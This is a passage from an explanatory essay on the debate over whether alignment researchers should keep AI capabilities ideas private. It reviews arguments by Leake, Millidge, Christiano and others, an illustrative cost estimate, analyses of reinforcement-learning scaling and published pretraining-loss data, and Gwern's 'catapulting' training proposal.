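Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, was a harder case. It might help people detect a dangerous model, but engineers who understand a system better can usually improve it too. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares had praised the research but encouraged people to keep it private if it could significantly advance capabilities. One commenter on the later request argued that interpretability had so far produced almost no gains in capabilities. Another pointed to Hyena, a new network design for handling long texts, whose creators credited interpretability research as an inspiration. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examined Hyena and a related design and concluded that the two designs would probably not bring powerful AI much closer, but showed that the risk was real.

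Tamsin Leake's *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024) went much further, asking people to keep nearly all such work, including interpretability, among trusted alignment researchers. Leake argued that even already public ideas could do more harm if more people paid attention to them, and that calling an idea dangerous still tells people it is powerful. In the comments, Leake made an exception for mostly theoretical work on what goals an AI should have, and for topics such as decision theory. Leake also admitted that no system for sharing research privately existed, and suggested that people who couldn't keep their ideas to themselves take up something other than AI, such as a video game.

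Most of the replies disagreed. One commenter argued that nobody can think about aligning AI without thinking about AI, and that the best people won't do their best thinking in "paranoid secrecy". Someone else asked how new researchers could establish themselves if they never published. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, thought Leake overestimated how easy it is to help capabilities by accident. Good ideas are rare, in Gao's view, and people ignore most of them without strong evidence or a famous name attached. The valuable knowledge is which ideas actually work, and finding that out usually takes experiments. (Beren Millidge had published a broader critique of strict secrecy by the end of 2023.)

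Another reply argued that secrecy would be a terrible trade if it slowed safety research by half. If ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and both groups are equally good, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up capabilities by only 10%. By the same arithmetic, even if published safety research helped capabilities as much as full-time capabilities work by the same people, secrecy would be worthwhile only if it slowed safety research by less than about 9%.

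This calculation treats everyone's contribution as equal, but one unusual idea can matter more than hundreds of ordinary ones. Leake's supporters cited the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Alignment researchers helped develop the technique, and OpenAI used it to turn a text predictor into a popular product. The commenter who had made the calculation doubted that the technique had sped up AI progress much. Habryka of LessWrong argued that profitable products also attract investment, which a count of researchers leaves out. Even so, the calculation makes a near-total ban hard to justify. Leake later described the aim more modestly, as getting people to weigh the decision to publish, because some weren't doing so enough.

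### Techniques, trends and arguments for investment

Separating three kinds of disclosure makes these proposals easier to compare. Other people can directly use a specific technique, such as a faster way to train a network. An analysis of trends, such as a scaling law, helps them predict what more computing power will achieve. An argument that a known method deserves investment can change what they decide to do, even though it may contain no new facts. *What are information hazards* quotes Bostrom's term for this last danger, "attention hazard", which means the danger of drawing attention to powerful ideas that are already known.

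| Proposal | Who it covers | New technique | Trend analysis | Case for investing in a known method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Its staff and collaborators | Yes | Only if it leads to faster training | Partly |
| Anthropic | Its own researchers | Generally | No | No |
| Soares | People working directly on capabilities | Asks them not to develop it | No | No |
| Leake | Everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

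*The Scaling Hypothesis* is mainly an argument for investment, based on trends that OpenAI had already published, and it contains no new training method. Leake's request would clearly have covered it, while Soares's and Anthropic's would not. Conjecture's rule came closer to covering it than either of those two. Its staff could not reveal that the company was using, or even interested in, a published method for training networks faster, because the company thought this would draw more attention to the method. However, the rule covered only what Conjecture revealed about itself, not what independent writers published.

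Anthropic made part of Gwern's argument in the same document that announced its restraint. It wrote that more computing power makes AI predictably better, and that training a leading model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, which left plenty of room for growth. Gwern had made the same point using a particle collider. Anthropic was trying to explain why AI might soon become dangerous, and it is hard to do that without also explaining why it might soon become very useful. Leake's proposal has the same problem, because it encouraged posts that would persuade capabilities researchers to stop, and the most persuasive posts would probably have to explain how powerful the researchers' work could become.

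Some people had applied the norm to the third kind of disclosure all along. *Just pivot to AI* explains why its writer, who had opposed impressive AI projects for this reason, gave up that restraint after ChatGPT. The writer thought an arms race had started, so people might as well build interesting things and try to steer AI in a good direction. The writer still opposed capabilities work at OpenAI and Anthropic, where a single big advance could leave much less time, so the remaining worry was in effect about techniques rather than persuasion.

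That change of mind came rather late, since the largest labs had their own counterparts to GPT-3 by May 2022. Keeping quiet after that could no longer have kept the idea from the companies best able to act on it, though it might still have kept it from investors and governments.

### Did LessWrong have a rule?

LessWrong appears never to have had a binding rule against posting capabilities ideas. The clearest early statement of its policy is *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies* (Pace, 2020), in which Ben Pace, a site administrator, refused a request to delete a post criticising the US government's response to the coronavirus. By contrast, Pace would have moved a design for a pathogen that could kill 1% of the world's population back to the author's drafts, then talked to the author. On AI capabilities, Pace mentioned only that the team had considered features for private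 discussion and for publishing in stages.

Kosoy wrote later that year that any policy for alignment researchers would be "entirely voluntary", since nobody could enforce it. A commenter pointed out that LessWrong's moderators could enforce one on the site, but authors who disagreed would publish elsewhere. Habryka's decision that July to promote Jones's post on AI overhang also applied only to that post.

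The moderators later became stricter about AI posts for a different reason. *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* warns new users that posts about AI face higher standards because the site receives so many of them. The team also declined to promise never to delete a post, because it could imagine regretting that promise. That left it free to remove a dangerous capabilities idea, but authors had no rule about what they could post. They decided for themselves, unless they worked somewhere with its own rules, such as Conjecture.

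## 2023 to 2026: do the labs already know what outsiders publish?

People who ask others to keep capabilities ideas private assume that the labs don't already know them. In 2023 Beren Millidge, who had worked at Conjecture, argued that the labs would already know most of them. He had at first found the case for secrecy fairly convincing, but he turned against it after seeing how secrecy worked in practice. He still thought that someone who discovered a completely new way to train models a hundred times faster should generally not share it.

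### Millidge's case against secrecy

Millidge compared capabilities research to an efficient market, where bargains don't last long because well-informed traders buy them. Similarly, many researchers in universities and companies are looking for ways to improve neural networks. They build on each other's work and soon find out by experiment whether an idea is any good. If an alignment researcher thinks of an idea in an afternoon, one of these people has probably tried it.

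The idea may still look new, because researchers can rarely publish negative results. A student whose clever idea fails usually moves on without writing it up, so if an idea is missing from the literature, several people may have already tried it without success. Someone who thinks an idea is too dangerous to pursue also has little reason to spend days checking whether it is original. Millidge had often heard people describe their ideas as extremely dangerous. When he later learned the details, he found that other researchers had published the same ideas years before, with mixed results.

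Secrecy stops people from correcting this mistake, because nobody can point out that a secret idea is old or wrong. Meanwhile, its owner seems both brilliant and responsible. In Millidge's market analogy, the price stays too high because nobody can bet against it. He also warned that leaders could use secrecy to avoid explaining their decisions or to stop staff from comparing notes about bad behaviour.

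Meanwhile, alignment research loses the people and criticism it needs. Most of the people who have advanced AI since 2012 were not experts then, and they could not have contributed if only experts had been allowed to read about AlexNet. Millidge expected alignment to depend on newcomers too. A small circle of trusted insiders would have too many ideas to review and would be unlikely to produce most of the necessary insights itself.

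He therefore proposed treating an idea as dangerous only if there is strong evidence that it improves capabilities more than a typical paper at a leading conference does, works in real systems at scale, is largely unknown in the field, and has no particular benefit for safety.

Millidge relies on personal experience, which probably makes his case look a little stronger than it is. He could only judge the ideas people eventually told him, and those with the best ideas may have kept them to themselves or taken them to a lab. But he had seen more of these supposed secrets than most of his critics.

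Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center ran the group that tested GPT-4, argued the same year that sharing information about what language models can and can't do would reduce risk even if it attracted more investment, because governments and companies can't prepare for abilities they don't know about. He also considered agents built from language models a relatively safe route to powerful AI, because they work in steps that people can read. He expected that investing in such agents early would use up the easy improvements and make later progress less sudden, much as OpenAI's defender had argued about the hardware overhang in 2020. Christiano was mainly defending the publication of test results and of any small improvements in agent design that were hard to separate from them.

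### Rare ideas, slow bets and famous names

One LessWrong commenter replied that Millidge should have counted ideas rather than people, because most work in a field applies a handful of central ideas, and a small group can discover one of those. Participants then discussed Claude Shannon, who showed that every communication channel has a single capacity, measured in bits, whatever kind of message it carries. One thought nobody else had been close to this result. Another thought engineers would soon have developed error-correcting codes without Shannon, because errors did much more damage in encrypted messages.

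The most useful suggestion was that how much one person matters depends on whether others can see the problem. Several groups were already working towards the transistor, so no single inventor mattered much, whereas few people had noticed the general problem of information. Every lab is trying to make language models cheaper to train, so the labs are likely to know already what a post about that contains. Millidge's argument is weaker for an idea that would replace language models.

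Another commenter agreed that people overuse secrecy but rejected some of Millidge's conditions. The commenter argued that if AI needs another fundamental change, someone has probably already proposed it and been ignored because it looks implausible or doesn't work yet. A stranger who repeats the proposal does little harm, even if it is right. The danger is greater when the person is a leader in the field, controls funding, explains things unusually well or releases code that anyone can run. The commenter also objected to requiring that an idea already work at scale. The first rockets would have lost to aeroplanes in any test, and without rocket fuel they would not have flown at all, but inventing the fuel was still progress.

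This commenter preferred to ask whether capabilities researchers would eventually publish the idea anyway, before AI became transformative. If so, an alignment researcher can often work on something else until they do. Waiting does little harm if there is other useful work to do, and none if the idea turns out to be wrong.

Labs can also know an idea without betting on it, as Gwern said of scaling in 2020, or without getting much out of it. A possible example of the latter comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread the blogger was still adding to in late 2026. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, so from then on every lab knew that large-scale reinforcement learning worked. At about that time, OpenAI's rate of progress on an index that combines many benchmarks roughly doubled. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025, although it had released a reasoning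 model early that year. nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same speed-up, a year late. The data are sparse, and a more popular explanation is that AI agents had begun to speed up Anthropic's research. If nostalgebraist is right, though, learning that the method worked was easier for Anthropic than using it well.

Labs act as if they know things their rivals don't. METR, the independent evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". So even leading labs don't have all of each other's useful knowledge. But this information came from inside a lab, and outsiders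 rarely have anything like it to publish.

### Ideas that only pay off at scale

Some ideas are hard for outsiders to test. An algorithm is scale-dependent if its benefit grows with the amount of training compute, so it may be useless or even harmful in a small experiment. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which a network uses only some of its parameters on each input, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a training run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25.

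A modern data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish the small run in about three days, which costs around $140 at $2 an hour. The large run would keep 10,000 such chips busy for a month and cost about $14 million. Someone who can only afford the small run would see a 10% gain, which is easy to mistake for noise, and would have no good way of knowing that it might become a fourfold gain in the large run.

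This partly supports Millidge. An outsider with such an idea usually can't show that it works, and labs receive plenty of unproven suggestions. But it also weakens the claim that old failures prove an idea is bad. An idea that failed on a student's small network may still work on a large one. Labs also have good reason to try ideas in small runs before paying for large ones, so they could reject the same idea after it fails in a small run.

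In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considered the related question of whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress without more computing power. He thought progress might be much slower if new algorithms kept depending on larger training runs, although he counted METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks as evidence against this. If he is right about the risk, even a lab's own researchers need growing compute to find out which ideas are good.

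### An illustrative estimate

A rough calculation helps show what people are disagreeing about. The inputs below are illustrative guesses, not measurements. Suppose an outsider posts an untested capabilities idea, and that:

- there is a 2% chance that the idea is right;
- if it is right, there is a 20% chance that the labs don't already have it;
- if they don't, there is a 10% chance that the post leads one of them to adopt it;
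- adopting it brings powerful AI forward by 180 days.

The expected speed-up is then

0.02 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 180 days = 0.072 days,

or about an hour and three quarters. A thousand such posts would give 72 days, provided they were independent. In practice many would repeat the same idea, so the total would be smaller. The average also hides a gamble. There would be about a 67% chance that none of the thousand posts made any difference, and a 33% chance that at least one brought powerful AI forward by six months.

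If each of 1,000 alignment researchers loses 0.072 days, or an hour or two, the field loses 72 researcher-days. On these numbers, a post would have to save other alignment researchers more than 72 days of work in total to be worth publishing.

| Change to the inputs | Expected speed-up per post | Compared with the original estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 days | 1 |
| Labs lack only 2% of right ideas | 0.0072 days | 0.1 |
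| Labs lack 50% of right ideas | 0.18 days | 2.5 |
| A well-known author raises the chance of adoption to 50% | 0.36 days | 5 |
| A right idea is worth ten years | 1.46 days | about 20 |
| Tests raise the chance that the idea is right to 50% | 1.8 days | 25 |
| Tests and a well-known author | 9 days | 125 |

Millidge might estimate that labs lack 2% of right ideas, while a critic might say 50%. For an untested post by a stranger, those estimates would put the time lost at ten minutes and four hours. For a tested idea from a well-known author, they would put it at roughly one day and three weeks. The most important factor is therefore whether anyone has shown that the idea works, especially since good evidence also makes adoption more likely. The chance of a ten-year breakthrough matters nearly as much but is much harder to judge in advance.

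The calculation applies to new techniques, so it doesn't fit an argument for investment like "The Scaling Hypothesis" very well.

### Ord's analysis of reinforcement learning

In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used the labs' public charts to estimate how well reinforcement learning scales. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students. One showed how the score rose with more reinforcement learning, and the other how it rose with more compute spent on answering. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could still tell that each axis covered about a hundredfold increase.

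Using 100 times more compute for answering raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need nearly 10,000 times the compute to raise the score from 20% to 80%. A later chart for o3, o1's successor, was fairly consistent with this estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase.

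Ord then compared this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times more compute than the last. Estimates by Andy Jones and the research group Epoch AI suggested that matching such a step would take about 1,000 times more compute for answering. Reinforcement learning would take about a million times more, because it needs twice as many tenfold increases as answering does for the same gain. Labs had started with so little reinforcement learning that the early increases added little to the total compute for training. Once a lab uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, as xAI seemed to have done with Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies that total by 5.5. Ord concluded that the gains available for little extra compute were nearly over and that more of the progress would have to come from letting models think for longer.

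Here the information went from the labs to an outsider. In the comments, Ord guessed that people at the labs had probably worked out much of the analysis already, but he was puzzled that nobody outside them had. One commenter thought someone else would soon have done it. Another doubted this, reasonably enough, since the o1 charts had been public for 13 months. The labs may well analyse their own results efficiently, but outside analysts were apparently slow to notice a fairly simple pattern.

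No lab is known to have acted on Ord's analysis. The large labs already had the original numbers. A smaller company could have learned more from the analysis, but mainly that copying the leaders' approach would soon become very expensive, which would give it little reason to race.

### OpenAI's loss data

Ord's forecast also assumed that progress from scaling up pretraining had stalled. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published data bearing on this assumption in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He gave the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought that labs urgently needed shared safety measures. He hoped they would agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they could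 understand and monitor their models well enough.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The annual improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 was barely better at prediction than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Ord's assumption therefore described OpenAI's models well when he wrote, but it was out of date within months because pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3. Ord worried that the curve's shape came from how OpenAI had measured it, but Mowshowitz doubted this. One possible problem is that GPT-4o divides text into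 tokens differently from GPT-4, which changes the loss per token. That could help explain the flat years, but not the steep fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed the method again.

Outsiders also can't tell from the data how OpenAI achieved the improvement. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as evidence that pretraining still works, but would have liked to see it plotted against training compute. Such a chart would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods, and would be much more useful to a rival. Loss also doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capabilities, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

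The LessWrong user gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the jump should not have surprised anyone who followed public reports. It was widely known, gw wrote, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had also described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research producing results all at once. OpenAI could then have used its existing computing power for several larger training runs in quick succession. gw offered this only as a default explanation, which any alternative would have to improve on. The account is plausible, but gw gave it after seeing the curve, and someone with the same public information in October would have had more trouble predicting a sevenfold acceleration.

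Twelve days after OpenAI's post, Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws and was now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) presented this as a response in kind and said that labs rarely share such data. The main effect so far has been more disclosure and a discussion of limits, roughly what Christiano had hoped would come from sharing information about capabilities.

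The disclosure could still help rivals in the way Norbert Wiener described, by showing them that a problem has an answer. OpenAI's chart included an unreleased model with a lower loss than any it had released, so a lab whose pretraining had stalled would learn that further progress was possible. Anthropic had its own measurements and probably didn't need the reassurance. A smaller lab might find the chart more useful, particularly when arguing for a larger budget.

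### Gwern's "catapulting" proposal

Gwern has published the kind of capabilities idea that the secrecy proposals were meant to keep private. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, begun in April 2024 and revised until June 2026, Gwern (2024) asks why neural networks know so much yet make such strange mistakes, while people remember little but generalise well. Gwern suggests that the difference lies in how they learn.

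The proposal is to build a network with far more parameters than its data seem to require, and train it for relatively few steps on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters, would be extremely high. This should keep the network from settling into solutions that rely on memorised detail. It would perform badly for most of its training, then "catapult" into a solution that generalises much as a person does. This resembles an effect called grokking, in which small networks memorise their training examples and sometimes learn the underlying rule much later.

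Gwern suggests testing this with models of several trillion parameters, using arithmetic and small images to see whether they can handle unusually hard or deliberately misleading examples. Few people outside the labs could afford the full test. A small experiment might miss the effect, and anyone who stopped a large one early would see only a bad model. The idea is therefore a good example of one that labs could have overlooked but could also easily ignore.

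Gwern rates the proposal as unlikely to be correct but gives it the top score for importance. It would not meet Millidge's conditions for secrecy, because nobody has shown that it works at scale and Gwern expects it to make AI safer as well as more capable. Leake's request would have covered it. If the illustrative estimate used a 10% chance that the proposal is right and a 50% chance that it is adopted, to allow for Gwern's reputation, the expected speed-up would be 1.8 days, 25 times that of a stranger's post.

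This time the information goes from an outsider to the labs, but it isn't clear that any lab has acted on it. A lab that tried the idea would probably not publish a failure, and would have good commercial reasons to keep a success secret.
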